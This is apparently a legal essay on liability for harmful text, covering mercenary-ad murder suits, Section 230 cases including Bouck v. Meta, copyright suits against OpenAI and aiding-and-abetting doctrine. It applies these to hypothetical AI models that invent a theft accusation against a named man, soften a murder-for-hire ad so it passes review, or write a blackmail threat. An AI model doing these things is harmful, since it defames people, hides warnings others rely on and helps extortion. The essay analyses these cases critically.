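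Both killings began with personal service advertisements in *Soldier of Fortune*, a magazine about mercenaries and military affairs. Robert Black, of Bryan, Texas, hired John Wayne Hearn through one ad, offering him $10,000 to kill Black's wife, Sandra. Bruce Gastwirth found Michael Savage through another and arranged the murder of his business partner, Richard Braun, outside Atlanta. An accomplice of Savage's shot Braun dead in his driveway and wounded Braun's 16-year-old son. The victims' families sued the magazine for negligence. The table draws on the Fifth Circuit's *Eimann v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc.* (1989) and the Eleventh Circuit's *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc.* (1992).

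| | *Eimann* (Sandra Black's murder) | *Braun* (Richard Braun's murder) |
|---|---|---|
| Key wording | "EX-MARINES", "weapons specialist", "high risk assignments" | "GUN FOR HIRE", "professional mercenary", "very private", "All jobs considered" |
| Callers, by the advertiser's account | About 90 percent wanted something illegal | 30 to 40 a week, most of them wanting a crime |
| Lawful work | Seven bodyguards placed with an oil company | At least one job as a bodyguard |
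| Question for the jury | Could a reasonable publisher, looking at the words or their context, interpret this as an offer of illegal activity? | Did the words themselves present a clearly identifiable, unreasonable risk of violent crime? |
| Jury's award | $9.4 million | $12.375 million, which the trial judge reduced to $4.375 million |
| Appeal | Reversed | Affirmed |

Both appeal courts used a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if

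B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. The precaution here was to refuse the advertisement.

In *Eimann*, the family showed that as many as nine of the roughly 2,000 classified advertisements the magazine had printed since 1975 were connected with crimes, which makes P about 0.45 percent. The Fifth Circuit put no figures into the formula, but the jury had assessed the family's losses at $1.9 million, which makes P × L $8,550 for each advertisement. This overstates the risk, since not all nine plots ended in murder. Even so, the fee for a classified advertisement was presumably far lower, so the income the magazine would have lost by refusing one can't alone explain why it won.

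The court found B to be large because it counted what everyone else would lose. Under the trial judge's instructions, a publisher could be safe only by rejecting every ambiguous advertisement for anything that might cause harm. The court noted that nobody can tell from a locksmith's entry in a telephone directory whether the locksmith commits burglaries, and that advertising matters to readers and pays for the articles.

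The family's own expert, the forensic psychiatrist Park Dietz, weakened their case. He had tried to identify code words that separated criminal advertisements from honest ones, but gave up because too many advertisements were ambiguous. One that led to a kidnapping and extortion plot had offered only "recovery and collection". Investigating Hearn wouldn't have helped either, because he had no criminal record and had given the magazine his real name, correct address and home telephone number.

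The balance was different for Savage's advertisement. In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine* (1990), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama reasoned that advertising criminal services has very little social value, so society loses almost nothing when a publisher refuses to print such an offer. The magazine argued that "gun for hire" was at worst ambiguous and resembled the everyday phrase "hired gun". Chief Judge Truman Hobbs replied that the other words in the advertisement changed the phrase's meaning, and that an offer of murder doesn't become acceptable because the advertiser would also take lawful work. The magazine's duty to act did not depend on the advertiser writing that he was "available to kill the victim of your choice".

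Tatro (1993), in *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune*, explains that the Eleventh Circuit distinguished *Eimann* on two grounds on appeal. The jury in *Braun* had to judge the advertisement by its words alone, without the rest of the magazine, and those words conveyed a readiness to commit crimes much more clearly than Hearn's advertisement in *Eimann* did. The trial judge had also told the jury that the magazine had no duty to investigate its advertisers.

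Tatro thought the decision was dangerous anyway. A publisher that fears a multimillion-dollar verdict may reject a harmless advertisement unless it is reasonably sure that no jury could see an offer of crime in it. The Los Angeles Times' *A Hit Job on Publications?* also found the outcome troubling after the Supreme Court let it stand. Their worry is reasonable, because jurors decide what was obvious after they have heard about the murder. The *Braun* instructions warned the jury against hindsight, but nobody can say how well such warnings work. The burden on honest advertisers is modest, however. Hobbs described the duty as a duty to "edit or remove" the advertisement, and Savage, who testified that he wanted only lawful jobs, could have advertised as a bodyguard.

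The two advertisements differed more in how visible the danger was to the magazine than in how dangerous they were. By the men's own accounts, Hearn's bland wording attracted much the same kind of caller as Savage's did. The magazine's advertising manager also interpreted the two alike. She testified in *Eimann* that she took "high risk assignments" to mean "gun for hire", in the sense of a professional bodyguard, and in *Braun* she explained "gun for hire" itself in a similar way. The courts made the duty depend on visible danger because a publisher can act on that without questioning its customers.

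This creates a problem for writing assistants that the courts in the magazine cases did not have to consider. Suppose Savage had asked an assistant to make his advertisement sound more professional, and it had replaced "gun for hire" with "high risk assignments" and dropped "all jobs considered". This would count as transformation, because the assistant would have added no substance. But it would have turned an advertisement that the magazine had a duty to refuse into one that it could safely print, and Savage would have been just as available for murder. Improving a text can remove the warning that the next person relies on, which is a reason to be more careful about softening an openly criminal text than about correcting its spelling.

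### When the words alone are unlawful

Courts have not required publishers to investigate everything they advertise. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), a reader sued over a tampon advertised in the magazine. The California Court of Appeal stressed that the magazine had done nothing to promote the product beyond printing the advertisement. Nobody could have detected the tampon's alleged danger by reading the advertisement.

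Housing advertisements are at the opposite extreme. Section 3604(c) of the Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to make, print or publish a notice about the sale or rental of a home that indicates a preference based on race, religion, sex or certain other characteristics. In *United States v. Hunter* (1972), a Maryland weekly newspaper had printed an advertisement for an apartment in a "white home". A federal appeals court held that the newspaper had violated the Act, even though a customer had written the words, because an ordinary reader would naturally take them as a racial preference. Congress exempted some owners who rent out part of their own homes from the ban on discriminating but not from the ban on advertising the preference, so a newspaper could break the law by printing a preference that the owner was legally free to act on.

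A year later the Supreme Court considered the case of a Pittsburgh newspaper that had grouped job advertisements under "Male Interest" and "Female Interest". The employers had stated no intention to discriminate, and the newspaper had printed a notice that the columns did not indicate any. As Hobbs recounted in *Braun*, neither point persuaded the Court, because the newspaper had contributed the headings and readers could see what they implied.

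If a landlord asks an assistant to translate "white tenants only" into Spanish, the assistant can see everything objectionable about the notice in the text, and a faithful translation would reproduce it. Whether the provider would then "make" a notice under the Act is unsettled, but it could hardly claim it lacked the relevant facts. The assistant could offer to translate the description of the apartment and leave out the preference. With the Hale draft, the assistant can see that the user is accusing Hale of theft, but the accusation is wrongful only if it's false, and the draft doesn't show whether it is.

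### Does a system that processes every word know what the text contains?

*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the best-known American libel case, was about an advertisement. In March 1960 supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. bought a full page in the *Times* to describe the treatment of civil rights protesters and ask for donations. They got several details wrong. For example, they wrote that the police had arrested King seven times, when the number was four. The advertisement did not name L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, but he sued the newspaper and a jury awarded him $500,000.

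The Supreme Court reversed the judgment and required public officials to prove actual malice. It observed that people who don't own a newspaper often depend on paid space to be heard, and that heavy liability would deny them that space. News stories in the *Times*'s files contradicted parts of the advertisement, but the advertising staff had not checked them and had relied on the sponsors' good reputation. The Court held that the stories did not show that the newspaper "knew" of the errors, because the knowledge had to belong to the people responsible for publishing the advertisement.

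A provider could make the same argument about its servers. The user's draft passed through them, and the model may even have mentioned the lack of evidence in its reply, but nobody responsible for the service had the accusation in mind. This is a strong defence against a claim that requires actual malice, but a weaker one against Hale, a private individual, because the Supreme Court has allowed states since 1974 to let such plaintiffs win by proving negligence. An organisation that carelessly fails to use information it has may be negligent even if nobody there was aware of it.

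The case for imputing knowledge to the provider starts from companies' use of software in place of staff. If an advertising manager had taken Savage's copy, *Soldier of Fortune* could not have escaped liability by showing that its directors never saw it. It would be odd if the magazine could escape by replacing her with a program that handled the same copy and could be set to block it, because a company could then avoid liability by automating the job. The draft also differs from the clippings in the *Times*'s files, which sat unread, because it determines the assistant's reply. The provider decides what its system should do when a user announces a plan to defraud someone.

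Providers also test for these failures. Henderson and colleagues describe "red teaming", in which researchers try to make a model produce harmful text, including false accusations against named people. A company that has run such tests knows that its model sometimes invents crimes. That general knowledge bears on whether the company designed the product carefully, but the company cannot tell from it whether a particular draft is harmful. In *Eimann*, the Fifth Circuit was willing to assume that the magazine knew other advertisements had led to crimes, but still found that it had no duty to reject Hearn's.

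But if processing a text counts as knowing whatever is wrong with it, the provider knows about every libel and fraud among billions of messages. The knowledge requirement that saved Eleazer Smith would then have no effect, and liability would in practice be strict. The rule could also recreate Prodigy's problem, because a provider that built a better detector would know about more violations, and so be liable for more, than a competitor that didn't look.

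Much of the disagreement comes from treating several kinds of knowledge as one. A model can reliably detect that the draft calls Hale a thief, but not whether he is one or what the user will do with the message. A fair rule would hold the provider responsible for what a competent human reader would notice in the words and the request, as the *Braun* jury did with the magazine, but not for facts that someone could learn only by checking an office cash box. The provider would be liable for helping with an open offer of violence or an explicitly discriminatory notice, but not for failing to detect a convincing lie.

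English law does not fit this rule well. Under section 1 of the 1996 Act, a defendant loses the defence if it had reason to believe that the statement was *defamatory*, and "Martin Hale is a thief" is defamatory whether or not it is true. If automated reading counted, a provider could lose the defence by translating an honest complaint. Parliament reduced this risk in 2013 by barring most claims against anyone other than the author, editor or publisher when it is reasonably practicable to sue one of them instead, and Hale could normally sue his colleague.

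To learn more than it could from the text alone, a provider would have to investigate the user. It might ask who will receive the message and what evidence supports it, search earlier conversations for signs of a grudge, or have an employee review the draft. Most users questioned would be honest. If accusations resembled the magazine's advertisements, with at most nine bad cases in 2,000, the provider would investigate about 220 users for each one who caused harm. Some would be reporting abuse or a crime by an employer and would have good reason to keep the details from a technology company. Hearn's clean record suggests that investigating might often turn up nothing even in the bad cases.

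Once an employee reviews the accusation, the provider can no longer argue that only the user has seen it, and the employee's knowledge could count as the company's. So a provider that pries into its users' purposes may harm their privacy and increase its own legal risk without finding out whether the accusation is true.

The assistant doesn't need to do any of this investigation when the user asks for supporting details, because it would have to invent them. A user who adds that it doesn't matter whether the details are true makes the problem as plain as Savage did with "gun for hire".

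## Co-creation: when help with a text makes the helper one of its authors

Printers, booksellers and magazines handled text that somebody else had written, but an assistant that adds a theft in March to the Hale draft has written part of the text itself. At some point, that makes its provider one of the authors. American courts have often had to decide where that point is since 1996, when Congress passed Section 230 in response to the *Stratton Oakmont* ruling against Prodigy. The statute protects online services from liability for what other people write, so a plaintiff usually has to show that the service helped write the text.

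### The elements of Section 230

The key sentence in the U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* forbids courts to treat the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". It therefore protects a defendant only if the defendant provides or uses such a service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else.

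AI providers should meet the first condition easily. The definition covers any service that gives many users access to a server, and it includes companies whose software can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or translate it. The law also protects ordinary users. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court ruled for a woman who had reposted someone else's article online. A colleague who forwards the accusation against Hale by email without adding anything would probably not be liable either, although section 578 of the Restatement would treat that colleague as if they had written it.

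A defamation claim always meets the second condition, because it treats the defendant as a publisher. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the protection also covers claims that treat a service as a distributor, even after the victim has complained. Demon lost its defence in England when Godfrey's fax arrived, but it would have won in the United States.

Most disputes about writing tools concern the third condition. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Several people can be responsible for the same text, so an AI provider can't rely only on the fact that the user started it. But almost every service changes its users' text, even if it only formats it. If every change counted as partial development, the statute would protect only services that left their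 users' posts alone, and it would recreate the problem Congress was trying to solve. Courts have therefore had to decide which changes count as development.

### Which changes count

Robert Smith, a handyman, had worked at the home of Ellen Batzel, a lawyer in North Carolina. He claimed that she had told him she was descended from a leading Nazi, and he concluded that the Nazis had looted her paintings. He emailed his suspicions to Ton Cremers, who made minor changes to the wording and sent the message to subscribers of his newsletter about stolen art. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that choosing the email and lightly editing it was not "development". It sent the case back on another point, because Smith said he had never meant the email for publication, and Section 230 would not protect Cremers if he should have realised that.

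The same court went further a few weeks later in *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com*. Someone had created a false dating profile for the actress Christianne Carafano, who then received threatening messages. The dating site had supplied a long questionnaire with multiple-choice answers, but the court held that the site was not responsible for the profile because no profile had any content until a user created one. That reasoning would protect nearly every AI assistant, since a model writes nothing until someone prompts it.

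The Ninth Circuit retreated from it in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people who wanted one. It required subscribers to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children by choosing from menus, and used the answers to decide which listings to show them. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content because it had written the questions and made people answer them. The site kept its immunity for an open box headed "Additional Comments", even though some subscribers used the box to state blunt racial or religious preferences. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2008), a site may lose its immunity under the new test if it "materially contributes" to the allegedly illegal content, but not if it provides "neutral" tools for communicating.

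In the judges' example, an editor who corrects spelling or trims a message for length keeps the protection if the edits are unrelated to what makes the message illegal. But an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork loses the protection, because removing that one word creates the libel.

*Jones v. Dirty World* (2014) shows how much a service can do without losing its protection. Nik Richie ran a gossip website and chose which anonymous submissions to publish. Several were about Sarah Jones, a Kentucky high school teacher and Cincinnati Bengals cheerleader. They included claims that she had slept with the whole team and had a venereal disease. Richie refused to take a post down and added crude remarks of his own. A jury awarded Jones $338,000, but the Sixth Circuit reversed the verdict because she was suing over statements other people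 had written (Justia, *Jones v. Dirty World Entm't*, 2014).

The trial judge had reasoned that Richie adopted the posts by commenting on them. internetcases' *Sixth Circuit holds thedirty.com entitled to Section 230 immunity* quotes the appeals court's reply that developing content means "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness", not "merely" augmenting content in general. The result is hard on Jones, because Richie's taunts made the posts more hurtful and his choice of submissions encouraged people to send more of the same. But if endorsing a statement counted as writing it, a service could lose its protection by praising a user's post, and the law would again discourage services from taking any interest in what their users say.

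Under this test, a provider should keep its protection when its assistant corrects "theif", because the accusation is libellous with either spelling. Translation should be safe too. Congress listed software that can "translate" content in 1996, and it would be strange to protect translation services and then withdraw the protection because they had translated something, although Congress may have been thinking of conversion between computer formats. But a mistranslation in which Hale *uses* the key resembles the deleted "not". An edit that changes "only he had the key" to "only he could have taken it" is harder to classify. The user has already called Hale a thief, so the provider could argue that the new wording adds only emphasis. Hale would answer that it adds a false statement about the evidence.

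The theft in March, which the assistant invented, is a material contribution on any reading of that term. In *Roommates.com* the court judged the menus and the comments box separately. Under the same approach, the provider would lose protection only for the theft, not for the user's three sentences.

### The advertisements that Meta's software helped to write

In March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the test to text that a generative AI tool had allegedly produced for fraudsters. The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* had lost money on shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. According to the court's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026), they had seen Facebook and Instagram advertisements in which well-known people appeared to endorse investment groups. One showed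 Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, and promised returns of 30 to 40 percent a day. People who responded ended up in WhatsApp groups where fake advisers urged them to buy the shares. Over eight days in January 2025, the price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 while the scammers' partners secretly sold 240 million shares. It then fell to 15 cents. The plaintiffs put their losses at more than $300 million.

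They sued Meta, which owns all three services, over the tools it offers advertisers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of the ruling. One tool, Flexible Format, selects among an advertiser's materials and chooses the layout. Another, Dynamic Creative, combines supplied images, text and audio in different ways. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to add new text and images and to write variations of the advertiser's text for different audiences. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers used these tools to produce at least 86 versions of the Subramanian advertisement.

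Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that all the offending content had come from the scammers. Seeborg rejected this, citing an experiment by a Reuters journalist who had prompted Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement asking people whether they were interested in making 10 percent a week. The tool produced versions of that question but also wrote a new line inviting readers to "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg said the tool would not have produced such language without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

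This is the closest American ruling so far to the Hale draft. The user supplies a short message and a purpose, and the software writes more in the same direction. Seeborg reasoned that the user's prompt causes the new words to be written but does not make the user their only author.

The weak point in this reasoning is that an advertisement promising 10 percent a week was already fraudulent before the software changed it. Under *Jones*, making unlawful content more persuasive isn't enough, so Meta could say that its tool had only augmented the scammers' fraud. The best reply is that "our proven system" is a separate factual claim, and a false one if no such system existed. A tool that added only "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", from the same output, would have a much better defence because that line is not a factual claim. Seeborg did not have to examine the advertisements sentence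 by sentence at this stage, and he didn't distinguish the tool that wrote text from those that rearranged it. An earlier ruling, *Forrest v. Meta*, had accepted that optimising an advertisement's appearance could be enough, which is hard to reconcile with the protection for spelling corrections and trimming.

The plaintiffs also claimed that Meta had aided the fraud, which under California law requires knowledge of it. Meta denied having any. Seeborg agreed that knowing about scams in general would not be enough, and that fraud often passes routine review unrecognised. But he called these advertisements "facially ridiculous" and held that a jury could infer that Meta knew of the fraud if they had passed its review. When Meta pointed out that its review relied heavily on automated systems, he found the response "confounding", because Meta had chosen to give the job to software. He added that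 Meta might have known even earlier, when a scammer asked the tool for an advertisement with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous returns.

Two law professors who write about online liability criticised this part of the ruling. Rebecca Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, argues that Meta had no specific knowledge of these advertisements, and that the decision penalises a company for automated review when one with no review would be safer from liability. She also asks how investors could reasonably have relied on such obviously absurd advertisements. Eric Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, complains that Seeborg dealt superficially with when a machine "knows" something. If the judge meant instead that Meta had deliberately avoided knowing, Goldman thinks he should have explained why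 handing review to machines counts as deliberate avoidance.

Tushnet's objection is the Prodigy problem again. It is a serious problem for the review system, but it has less force against the tool that wrote the advertisements. A company can stop reviewing what its customers submit, but a text generator can't write anything without processing the request, so the company can't reduce its exposure there by reviewing less.

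### What the ruling did not decide

Meta had asked for dismissal before either side had to produce evidence, so Seeborg took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. He did not find that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative to write any particular false sentence, and the line about a "proven system" came from the journalist's test. The defendant also has to establish a Section 230 defence, so a case can proceed past this stage if the plaintiffs allege facts that could put that defence in doubt. No other judge has to follow a district court's ruling.

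Seeborg's decision the same day in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms* shows how much depends on the allegations. The plaintiffs there were financial professionals whose names and faces scammers had used in similar advertisements. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), they alleged that the scammers alone had created the advertisements. They argued that Meta had developed the content by using machine learning to show it to more people. Seeborg held that this was only "facilitation" of other people's content by neutral tools, and that Section 230 barred the main claims. He gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend.

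The two outcomes fit the material contribution test, because spreading a finished advertisement adds nothing false to it. But they show only that the plaintiffs described Meta's software differently in the two schemes, not that it did different things. Not all courts agree about amplification. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit treated an algorithm's recommendations as the company's own speech.

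The *Bouck* plaintiffs' success lasted less than three months. On June 11, 2026, Seeborg dismissed the case under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars large state-law class actions over misstatements connected with trading in nationally listed securities. Meta argued that if it had helped write the false advertisements, as the plaintiffs said, the plaintiffs were suing over false statements that had led them to buy shares. Seeborg agreed, reasoning that the Act applied if Meta's statements had mattered to the purchases, and that the claims failed anyway if they had not. The plaintiffs could still sue under federal securities law, but Goldman doubts they will, because such claims are hard to plead.

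He calls this a "switcheroo", because the argument that defeats the Section 230 defence also defeats the plaintiff's claim. It happened to the plaintiffs in *Roommates.com* too. In 2012, four years after the site lost its immunity, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the Fair Housing Act doesn't apply to people choosing who will share their home. Section 230 is only a defence, so a provider that loses it can still win the case. Hale would still have to prove publication and fault, although the 1998 Act wouldn't bar a libel claim about an office cash box.

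### The dispute over generative AI

Goldman suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 doesn't cover anything new that a model writes, as opposed to material it repeats word for word. Christopher Cox, who co-wrote the statute as a congressman, had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) quotes him as saying that Section 230 "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court argument that year, remarking that AI can generate poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content.

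In a 2023 Techdirt article, the lawyer Jess Miers argued for protection on the grounds that ChatGPT's output depends on other people's information, both in the user's prompt and in the training data, and that the model works much like a search engine or autocomplete. *Carafano* and *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) give this argument some support. In *O'Kroley*, Google's automatic excerpts had placed a man's name next to words about indecency with a child, which came from an unrelated case. The Sixth Circuit held that Google was protected because it had only shortened and displayed text that others had written.

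That argument works for a summary whose errors come from the source, but not for claims the assistant invents. Neither the user nor the training data supplied the claim that Martin Hale committed a theft in March, just as no document accused Mark Walters of the embezzlement that ChatGPT attributed to him. If nobody else provided the information, the statute's third condition is not met. Miers seems to have moved towards this view. She told Brown that chatbots express their developers' "editorial framing", which makes the companies at least partial creators of the output.

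A company might instead claim that the chatbot is the other "information content provider". The UCLA law professor Eugene Volokh has objected that this would leave a libelled person with nobody to sue. The wording is also a problem, because the definition covers a "person or entity" and a model has no legal existence apart from its provider. In the Hale case, the libelled person could still sue the user, but a user who honestly believed the assistant's details might not have been at fault.

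What the user does affects whether it is fair to hold the company liable. Miers finds it hard to justify liability when a company has taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately bypasses them, and she expects that generative AI will eventually need an immunity designed for mixed authorship. Goldman has suggested that the law could end up treating the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators". That description fits a draft that a user starts and a model extends. But someone who asks for details to support an accusation hasn't bypassed any precautions, and a provider can expect such requests.

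In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed removing the protection whenever a claim involves a service's use of generative AI. The bill did not become law. Brown opposes a blanket exclusion because courts could no longer consider the user's role and smaller companies might withdraw useful tools. An exclusion would also make liability depend on the technology used. A provider would lose its protection for correcting "theif" with a language model but keep it for doing the same with an ordinary spellchecker, although neither adds anything to the accusation. The material contribution test already distinguishes such corrections from invented facts.

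A binding answer from the appeals courts may take years. On August 10, 2026, in *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit held that a company that loses a Section 230 motion early in a case can't appeal straight away. EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs, notes in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the judges did not rule on the Section 230 arguments, which concerned the design of social media. Sophia Cope of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that services will have to go through long, expensive lawsuits before they can appeal. A small provider might settle a weak claim, or refuse risky requests, to avoid that expense.

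*Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that investors in two cases much like *Bouck* appealed after another judge dismissed their claims, but that dismissal rested on the securities statute. *Forrest*, in which the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest is suing Meta over cryptocurrency scams that used his likeness, may be more informative. American Banker reported in mid-2026 that the two sides were exchanging evidence. That evidence could show what Meta's tools contributed to an advertisement.

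### Continuing a copyrighted text

Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law, so courts in copyright cases cannot rely on it to decide who is responsible for a continuation. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it attached a hundred examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced its journalism. To get them, the newspaper had given the model the opening of an article, and the model had continued with long passages nearly identical to the original.

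OpenAI answered that the user had caused the copying. In a blog post in January 2024, it accused the newspaper of manipulating prompts, often by including long excerpts. In a court filing the next month, it said that getting the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts and that ordinary people don't use its products this way. The newspaper's lawyer replied that what OpenAI called "hacking" was simply a search for evidence of copying.

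OpenAI's point is convincing about how often the problem occurs, and so about how much harm it does, but less convincing about where the words came from. If a user pastes the first three paragraphs of an article and the model supplies the fourth word for word, the fourth didn't come from the user. The excerpt made that paragraph the most likely continuation, but the model could reproduce it only because it had learned the text in training. Seeborg's remark about inspiration fits this case even better than his own, because the scammers' tool was writing something new.

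In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the claim that OpenAI contributes to infringement by its users. He thought it plausible that users were obtaining copies and that OpenAI had reason to know. Like *Bouck*, this was a ruling on allegations, and the case is still pending.

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that users produce the chatbot's output and are responsible for it, according to a report on SpaceDaily. On November 11, 2025, the regional court in Munich, which later ruled against Google's AI Overviews, decided largely in GEMA's favour. It held that memorising the lyrics in the model and delivering them to a user were both acts of reproduction, according to Meese (2025) in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI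 for unauthorised reproduction*.

The court held OpenAI responsible because the company had chosen the lyrics as training data, trained and operated the models, and was responsible for their design and for what they memorised. The judges added that the models generated the specific content of the outputs, according to the English version of the court's press release in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. According to Conventus Law's summary, the judges saw users as merely triggering the model's internal processes.

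Those reasons are persuasive when a user asks for a song by name, since the user contributes only the request. They would probably also apply when a user pastes the first verse and the model supplies the second. The case is different when a user pastes the whole song and asks for a spelling check, because the lyrics would appear in the output even if the model had never memorised them. The court left room for such distinctions by stressing that the prompts were simple. OpenAI announced that it would appeal the judgment, which was not final.

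A provider can prevent this kind of copying more easily than it can catch a false accusation, because it can compare its model's output with the training data and block close matches before the user sees them.

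## Aiding and abetting: knowing or intended help with a wrong

Under the law of aiding and abetting, a person who helps someone else commit a wrong may also be liable for it, even if the help added no new content. A provider can therefore be liable for a text without being one of its authors. This matters most for transformations such as translation. The material contribution test protects the provider of an assistant that translates a message faithfully, but a faithful translation can still help a user commit a wrong.

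Suppose the user who wrote about Martin Hale now adds: "I know he didn't take it. I'm going to tell him this goes to the whole office unless he pays me £500. Make it scarier." The user has announced a plan to blackmail Hale. The assistant might write the threat or translate one the user had already written.

A prosecutor or claimant has to prove that someone else committed a wrong, that the defendant gave help that counts, and that the defendant had the required state of mind. If the user deletes a blackmail message without sending it, nobody has aided a blackmail, because none took place, although England has separate offences for encouraging or assisting a crime that never happens. The help doesn't have to be indispensable, but civil courts require it to be substantial, and failing to prevent a wrong rarely counts as help. The state of mind is the most difficult element, because a criminal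 court can generally punish a helper as if the helper had committed the crime.

### Whether knowledge is enough

Joseph Peoni sold counterfeit banknotes to a man named Regno, who resold them to another man, Dorsey. The police caught Dorsey with the notes, and Peoni was convicted of helping him possess them. A federal appeals court reversed that conviction in *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Judge Learned Hand wrote that someone who aids a crime must "participate in it as in something that he wishes to bring about". Peoni knew the notes were fake and that Regno might well resell them, but he had been paid and did not care who ended up with them.

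Hand's test requires purpose. It protects ordinary sellers, who would otherwise have to stop serving anyone they had reason to distrust. But it also seems to protect a shopkeeper who sells a gun to a man he knows is about to commit murder, if the shopkeeper cares only about the money.

The California Court of Appeal looked for a middle position in *People v. Lauria* (1967). Lauria ran a telephone answering service and admitted knowing that some of his customers were prostitutes. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring with three of them. The court held that a jury could infer a supplier's intent from knowledge if he had a stake in the crime (for example, because he charged criminals more), if the service had no lawful use, or if criminals bought far more of it than lawful customers would need. As an example of a product with no lawful use, the court cited a directory of prostitutes sold by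 an English publisher. None of these conditions applied to Lauria, who charged everyone the same for a service that doctors and plumbers also used.

The judges added that knowledge alone might be enough for a serious crime. They thought an answering service that knowingly carried messages for an extortion scheme might be liable, although one that did the same for prostitution, a misdemeanour, was not. This is a sensible compromise, since a supplier gives up little by refusing to help with extortion and the victim has a lot to lose. Its legal standing is less secure, because the charge in *Lauria* was conspiracy, and in 1984 California's Supreme Court required proof that people accused of aiding a crime intended to help it, not just that they knew about it.

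In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court treated some knowing help as intended help. During a drug deal, a buyer grabbed a bag of marijuana and ran, and someone in the sellers' group fired at him. Prosecutors argued that Justus Rosemond either fired the gun or helped whoever did. The Court held that a helper must do something to further the crime and must intend to facilitate all of it, including the use of the gun. Someone who actively takes part in a drug deal has that intent if he knows in advance, while he can still walk away, that a companion is armed. The Court expressly left open the case of a gun-shop owner who knows what a customer will do with a gun and doesn't care.

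English courts have been harder on sellers who are indifferent to the buyer's crime. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator at a colliery told a lorry driver that his load was nearly four tons over the legal limit. The driver said he would risk it, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court held the Coal Board guilty of aiding the driver's offence. Mr Justice Devlin said that a man who deliberately sells a gun for use in a murder can be an accomplice even if he cares only about the profit.

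The operator's warning didn't help the Board, because he handed over the ticket anyway. Assistants often do something similar when they advise a user to make sure a message is accurate and then write it. Under *Gamble*, a warning followed by the requested help could even count against the helper, because it proves the helper saw the problem.

In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime and must know any existing facts that make it criminal. Jogee had urged on a friend, who then stabbed a man to death. Under the earlier cases, a jury could convict Jogee of murder if he had foreseen that the friend might kill. According to the UK Supreme Court (2016) press summary, those cases had taken "a wrong turning", and foresight is only evidence of intent, though sometimes strong evidence. After the ruling, someone who sells weapons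 without caring how the buyer uses them can still be an accomplice to any crime within the expected range, according to *R v Jogee (Appellant)*, a summary by the law reform charity JUSTICE.

The disagreement matters less for writing than for selling. If a human ghostwriter read the user's message and composed the threat to Hale, almost any court would convict, because blackmail is a serious crime and the ghostwriter would have joined in it with full knowledge, as *Rosemond* requires. A translator who turned the user's own threat into Spanish for the normal fee would be guilty in England, but could at least argue in Hand's court that they had no interest in whether Hale paid. The choice between knowledge and purpose matters most for transformation, where the helper adds nothing to the threat.

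### Weighing the help against the knowledge

US civil courts take much of their approach from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which the help was mostly paperwork. Bernard Welch, a burglar, shot and killed Michael Halberstam, a Washington doctor who came home during a break-in. Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, had lived with him for about five years while he went out in the evenings and returned with stolen silver and jewellery. She typed letters to buyers, kept inventories and did the accounts. She wasn't present at any burglary and said she had known nothing about them.

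The court held Hamilton liable for the killing. It required that Welch committed a wrongful act that caused injury, that Hamilton was generally aware of her part in something illegal, and that she knowingly gave substantial assistance. It concluded that she must have known he was stealing property at night, and that violence was a foreseeable result of burgling houses. It used the six factors in the table to decide whether her help was substantial.

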